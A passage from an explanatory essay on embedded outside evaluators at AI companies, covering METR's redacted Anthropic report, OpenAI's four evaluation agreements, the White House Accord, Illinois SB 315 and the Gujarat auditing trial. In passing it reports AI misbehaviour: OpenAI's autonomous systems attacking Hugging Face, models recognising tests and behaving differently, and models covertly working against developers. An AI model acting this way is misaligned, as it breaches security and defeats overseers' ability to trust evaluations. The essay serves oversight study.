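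Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as an improvement to the training method. A company can protect the first kind by keeping the data on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. It could also run the examiner's search itself and return only the scores, although the examiner would probably need to see some raw data to design a good search. The company has little beyond a confidentiality agreement to protect the second kind, because the examiner will remember what she read.

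But companies already accept this risk with their own staff. Competitors regularly try to hire AI researchers, and Casper and colleagues think employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on such knowledge. An examiner who works for several companies poses a greater risk than one who works for only one, and conflict-of-interest rules would have to cover that. Some secrets also deserve less protection. Bucknall and colleagues list protection from copyright claims among the reasons a company might hide its training data, but that is a poor reason to hide it from an examiner.

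The demand on staff time is the most ordinary objection and probably the easiest to deal with. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything each time. Tests of the finished model can still delay a release, but examiners can study a training run while it is under way, which gives a company worried about delay a reason to let them in earlier.

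## What have examiners working inside AI companies been free to publish?

Until recently, examiners usually needed the company's permission to publish what they found, even when they had all the access they needed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, who had to submit anything they wanted to publish for written approval. The outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own findings about them, and the terms of the contract were all confidential. OpenAI reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let several testers publish.

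METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has described one edit it made under such terms. Before OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, it retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become, and asked METR to review the method. METR made 17 recommendations and called six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had met five of the six but had not fully met the other, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. In its draft discussion of that recommendation, METR mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, and METR disclosed it in a footnote. But readers had most reason to want the comparison here, because this was the one urgent recommendation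 OpenAI had not fully met.

By spring 2026 METR could publish more. METR (2026) found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it published that review along with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could state that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

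### What did the companies promise in September 2026?

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Altman's pledge, made on 12 September, came after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

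Outside experts replied within a week. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed it, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports. Its conditions include the following:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control.
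- Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under.

Casper and colleagues had already asked auditors to state their access and methods.

Three days later, the AI governance research group GovAI published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommended that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

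### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

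Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything itself because some information could help people with bad intentions and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see that information and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. This can work well as long as the public gets enough of the evidence.

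METR's first large report under these terms, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out on 5 November and tested that condition. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work therefore began a month before the pledges. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times, reviewed internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and saw benchmark scores for models Anthropic had not released.

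Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and neither 1.3 times nor 3 times the old rate would have surprised them.

The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses could put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 might mean that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

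METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the result.

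### How much did Anthropic redact?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

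METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The report has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR states that the table and the notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the descriptions are vague because precise ones would have revealed what was redacted.

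Readers can therefore see where material was redacted, but some of the redactions cover the most important parts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration were redacted. Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and has not seen the full report, so she has to rely on her colleagues' judgment, as other readers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

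Limits on what examiners can publish already affect debate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's share is below half, not 80%. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so a sensible company would buy more computing power for experiments, which would account for some of the progress. The objection is reasonable, and METR may have a good answer, but anyone who wants to compare the two arguments can read only Tadepalli's in full.

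Anthropic has also refused to give the full report to Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science. Byrne asked for it on 27 November, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. In a reply with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

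Byrne has the better argument about Anthropic's stated reason, since a competitor learns nothing from a document that only a committee has read. Anthropic could answer that a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than six people using company laptops. But it could reduce that risk by having the committee read the report on Anthropic's premises, where METR read the underlying data.

### What does a report on research speed show about checking explanations?

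METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, not how its models work internally. According to Brinsa, METR relied on interviews and company records. It did not try out the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. The report therefore cannot be used to judge whether Anthropic's text-producing tool reads activations correctly, or how far Claude Mythos Preview's good behaviour depends on recognising tests.

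METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is still the best available example of an outsider checking a company's account of itself from the inside. Brinsa recounts that in the public version, published in August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI substantial but less than a doubling. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. There, Anthropic judged that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from Anthropic's own data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

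Even a small difference matters here because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the fastest rate of progress the company had sustained before AI contributed much. The company's sentence was defensible, but readers of only the public version could not have known how close the private estimate was to that threshold, and METR was free to say so.

METR was also free to publish its disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

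METR was also able to publish scores for Anthropic's newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks these scores rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its usual pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

An embedded evaluator who checked a claim about a model's internals under the same terms would probably face the same limits. She could report that Anthropic's 6.5% figure for unspoken test awareness was about right, or that it seemed too low to her. But if her reason was a detail of how Anthropic had trained the model, the company could remove that detail from her report, and readers would have to decide how much to trust her. According to Brinsa, METR conceded that its own readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

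### What are OpenAI's four agreements?

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
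|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, a test of its monitors | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Duration | Four months | Continuing collaboration | Two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
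| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring records, some researchers | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | The public | The public and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
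| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | Findings as the work progresses | Independent, subject to redactions and delays | Editorial control, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

The terms are more generous than those of OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work. The final reports will list questions Apollo could not assess. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying.

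Transluce's terms, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, are the most fully documented. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the board's safety committee, and the committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

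The weak point is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, at least one of which Transluce will examine. If that model deceives its testers more often than related models that have been released, the committee will learn of it without the public being told. This omission matters because companies may use such a model for months to build its successor.

### Can evaluators publish what employees tell them?

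Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Apollo is assessing whether training encouraged a model to work against its developers. An engineer mentions that her team saw alarming reasoning halfway through the run and retrained the model until it disappeared. Apollo then has three possibilities:

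1. It can ask OpenAI to confirm the account formally, and publish it if OpenAI does.
2. It can look for proof in the training records it has access to, and publish what it finds there.
3. If OpenAI declines and the records don't settle the matter, it cannot publish the account. It can say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or only partly informed, and an evaluator should look for better evidence than a casual remark. But it gives OpenAI the most control over information that nobody wrote down. The right to report a refusal helps, because repeated refusals would look bad, although readers would not know what any of them was about.

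Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. An employee worried about a model might well keep quiet if the company will hear about it first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urge OpenAI to keep Altman's September pledge and state clearly how employees may work with outside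 safety organisations. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but a written rule would help both employees and evaluators.

### Who will learn what Goodfire finds?

Goodfire is the only one of the four engaged to interpret the internals of OpenAI's models, and its researchers will do so while OpenAI trains the models. Apollo Research and METR will test checkpoints and read records, and Transluce will read chains of thought. As models write down less of their reasoning, outsiders most lack evidence about what happens inside them.

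Goodfire's work with OpenAI has a different purpose from the other arrangements. OpenAI describes the main aim as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

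That seems fair, and contract work can be very useful. Anthropic's text-producing tool, for example, helped its researchers trace a model's stray Russian answers to faulty training data. If Goodfire finds a similar problem in one of OpenAI's training runs, OpenAI's researchers need to hear about it at once rather than read about it in a public report six months later.

Suppose Goodfire finds, halfway through a run, that the model represents the idea of being tested whenever it refuses a dangerous request. An OpenAI researcher would ask how to change the training. An outsider, such as a government, would ask how often this happens, whether the change removed the tendency or just its visible signs, and whether earlier models already in public use have the same problem. Goodfire could answer these questions, but its agreement does not make the outsider its main reader. The published findings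 may well describe methods that worked, which would help other researchers but tell the public little about whether to trust a particular model.

Goodfire's findings are also hard for outsiders to check. Its analysis runs on its own platform, and interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations that are wrong. OpenAI's researchers can test a finding by changing the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted, but outsiders would need the same model and similar tools. Readers of Transluce's report face a much smaller obstacle, since some of them could run their own tests on the released models.

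OpenAI could reduce the problem without changing Goodfire's job. Apollo Research is testing four claims, one of which is that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Goodfire's evidence is directly relevant to that claim, so OpenAI could let Apollo examine the evidence and report on whether it is sound. The engineers would still hear about a fault first, but Apollo, whose main audience is the public, would also have seen it.

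### Is this what Altman promised?

Transluce, one of the evaluators, writes that its arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Without those conversations, an evaluator who sees only the documents she requested may never learn what else she should have asked for.

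Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and thinks highly of the organisations OpenAI chose. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges from late September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. He hopes the pilot is a step towards that promise rather than a retreat from it.

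OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the evaluators are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. Selective access makes sense for a pilot, since a team with six weeks will probably learn more from the right twenty documents than from a million Slack messages, but it is not the "employee-like" access the term describes.

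Both companies also have legitimate reasons for caution. Stolen model weights or details of a dangerous ability could do harm, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and provides the devices they work on. These precautions barely limit what evaluators can learn or say. Commercial secrecy limits them much more, and that concern is harder to dismiss now that METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

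This kind of secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a training method from competitors than to withhold the evidence from everyone outside the company. OpenAI has accepted this by agreeing that its board's safety committee will get Transluce's full findings. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so the agreement doesn't give the full findings to any outside authority.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the September pledges on access than OpenAI's is. The comparison on publication is less clear. Anthropic had no power to veto the examiners' report, but its redactions removed most of the best evidence. OpenAI's evaluators have only just begun and have not yet published their assessments.

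## Does it matter who chooses and pays the examiner?

An examiner who is free to publish may still go easy on a company that can decline to hire her again. Nobody has measured how much this affects examinations of AI. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how factories' pollution auditors were chosen and paid (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

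### What happened when polluters stopped hiring their own auditors?

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

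Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. For example, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% did, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

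1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

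They scored accuracy by calculating, for each pollutant,

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. If an auditor reports 140 units, the reading on the repeat visit is 200 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is −1, which means the auditor understated the pollution by one standard deviation. A perfect match scores 0. The researchers averaged these results over water and air pollutants.

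Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

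The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat visits achieve less if the auditor's next job depends on a reputation for leniency.

### Which parts would work for AI?

An outside body could assign examiners to AI companies and pay them from a common fund, but the small size of the field would weaken the effect. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine the most capable models. A company and its examiner would therefore both expect to be paired again soon.

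Repeating the examiner's work is harder for AI explanations than for chimney emissions. Two competent teams may get opposite answers about whether an explanation is faithful if they use different tests, whereas they should get roughly the same number if they sample the same chimney a few days apart. If a fund paid examiners to agree with a second team, the examiners would have a reason to copy that team's method, whether or not it was a good one.

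The Gujarat approach would suit tests with a clear answer. A second team could rerun an experiment with matched loan applications and count how many decisions change. For methods that examine a model's internals, an accrediting body could test the examiners by giving them models with planted behaviours, like those of Sheshadri and colleagues, and checking who finds them. This would at least identify examiners who find very little, although planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

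Surprise visits would also be less useful for testing AI than for inspecting industrial plants. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution filters just for the day. An unannounced visit could catch a plant doing this. But a language model can detect a test from the wording of the task, even if the examiner gives no notice.

The examiner's identity may matter too. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce describes an experiment that varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the task the same. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but an embedded evaluator who works through a company account might see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

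### How independent are the experts?

Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, the interpretability company that now helps OpenAI monitor its training runs. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

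These interests conflict. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit from an embarrassing finding, while a firm that hopes to sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to avoid one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two cancel out. There is no evidence that Goodfire has softened or exaggerated its findings. The ties matter less while its main readers are OpenAI's engineers, who need accurate findings to fix their model, but would matter much more if a government relied on Goodfire's work as evidence that the model was safe.

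Examiners' friendships with company staff are harder to regulate than their shareholdings. METR has disclosed social ties to company staff, which helps, but readers cannot tell whether a friendship influenced a report. Embedding examiners in a company may create more such ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks struggle to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both may have a professional interest in how companies arrange audits, but their concern is plausible.

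One could reasonably reply that excluding everyone with connections to developers would exclude most of the competent people. Chiodo himself thinks an audit team needs someone with the relevant expertise for every role in the development team. He also says auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents may be as useless to them as none. An auditor with that expertise and access will probably know some of the developers already, or will soon. Donnelly and colleagues, who tested ways to detect when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so, held no positions at AI companies, but they had to work on an open model.

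The Gujarat trial suggests a compromise, because it kept the existing auditors and had engineering colleges check their work. Experts with ties to AI companies could likewise examine models while university researchers with no commercial stake repeated some of their tests. This would counter financial pressure more than the influence of friendship. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their trial is only weak evidence against this, since random assignment also broke up existing relationships, and a pollution auditor spends about three days a year at each plant, whereas METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices.

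### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks for long periods. Both groups use internal records and talk to employees, so their daily work may be similar, but their legal positions are very different.

An American bank cannot choose its federal examiners or dismiss them. They can legally inspect the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can fine the bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice, or remove a manager. METR has only the access that Anthropic has agreed to give it and cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

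National banks pay fees for their supervision, but a government agency sets the fees and assigns the examiners, and a bank that dislikes a finding cannot switch to another examiner. Company money therefore does not necessarily make an examiner dependent on the company. For AI, too, who pays the examiner may matter less than whether the company can withhold payment.

Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners in that they can publish, while bank examination reports are generally confidential. But a bank's supervisor still sees the evidence, whereas Anthropic has so far refused to show a British parliamentary committee METR's full report on research speed. Evaluators without legal powers depend on public pressure, so redactions weaken them more than confidentiality weakens bank examiners.

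Legal powers make it more likely that an honest finding will have consequences, though even a bank examiner who has them may become friends with the people being examined. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports.

### Who chooses the auditor under the White House Accord?

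Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later coverage lists under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use
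- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

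Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls they will assess. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

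The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose their business relationships before they start and submit to independent reviews of their work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the gap she describes is still real.

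She also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design. Goodfire's work for OpenAI could easily put it in this position. If its tools became part of OpenAI's safety controls, Goodfire would be a poor choice to audit those controls, however skilled its researchers are.

### What will Illinois auditors check?

In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

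The company still chooses the auditor and writes much of what the auditor checks. Akerman, another law firm, describes the audit as a test of whether developers follow their own stated protocols. If a company promised to inspect a model's activations, the auditor would check whether it did, but might not have to check whether its staff interpreted the activations correctly. As in California, if a company promises no interpretability work, the auditor has none to check.

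The law regulates auditors more than the White House Accord does. Auditors must have suitable expertise, avoid specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Cooley (2026). *Illinois SB 315*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, adds that they may have no financial interest in the developer. That wording might still allow a developer to own shares in its auditor.

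In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column reprinted in a trade publication for accountants, Bramwell (2026) complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Accountants might want that work for themselves, but the complaint is fair. General auditing standards cover how to collect and document evidence, but not how to test whether an explanation of a neural network is true.

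The company may redact the auditor's report before sending it to the state and publishing it. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can, and keep the full version until five years after it stops deploying the model. DLA Piper notes that the law gives the state no explicit right to see that version. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, by contrast, the EU's highest court required a company to show the information it claimed was secret to the authority or court that would decide what to disclose.

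Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley, which advises companies on audits, warns that a report could guide regulators and be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A company that takes this warning seriously has a reason to choose an auditor who will write cautiously.

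Neither the accord, as Mascellino describes it, nor the Illinois law requires a company to explain how its models reach their outputs.

### Could a clearinghouse choose the auditors?

The proposal closest to the Gujarat trial comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system and new audit firms, which could enlarge the pool of experts.

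| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution against legal limits |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | The same limits, with some readings repeated |
| Examination of US national banks | A government agency | Banks, through fees the agency sets | Compliance with the law and sound banking |
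| White House Accord | The company | The company | Whether the company's controls work |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | The law's framework rules and the company's own framework |
| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Model safety, under standards still to be set |

The clearinghouse would remove the auditor's main reason to please the company. But a company that expected a bad report might not opt in. Gujarat, by contrast, could punish a plant that filed no audit, yet about three in ten plants still filed none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. The federation's four main recommendations also don't include repeating some of the auditors' tests, an important part of the trial.

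Political influence is another risk. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight, yet its clearinghouse would put audit firms under direct government oversight. Private auditors would do the technical work, which may help, but officials could still influence which firms were accredited.

According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers, but the developers would hire them. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient of the licensed ones.

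The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more concerned with what the auditors examine. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. One of its examples is New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group sets out eight conditions for effective assessment. In its overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

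By these criteria, an independently chosen auditor could still do a useless audit. If the clearinghouse sent her only to check whether a company had filed its safety documents, she could report honestly and still learn nothing about whether the company's model recognises when it is being tested. The Gujarat auditors did not have this problem because the law had already set pollution limits and everyone agreed on how to measure pollution.

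Neither the White House Accord nor the Illinois law would help Alice, because both concern the developers of frontier models. But the Gujarat method would suit her bank much better than it suits OpenAI. There are thousands of lenders, so a regulator could assign examiners at random without pairing the same examiner and lender every year. The examiners could take a sample of refusal letters and rerun the applications with changes, to check whether the letters named the factors that mattered. A second team could repeat a fifth of the tests, knowing what results to expect if the first team had been honest.
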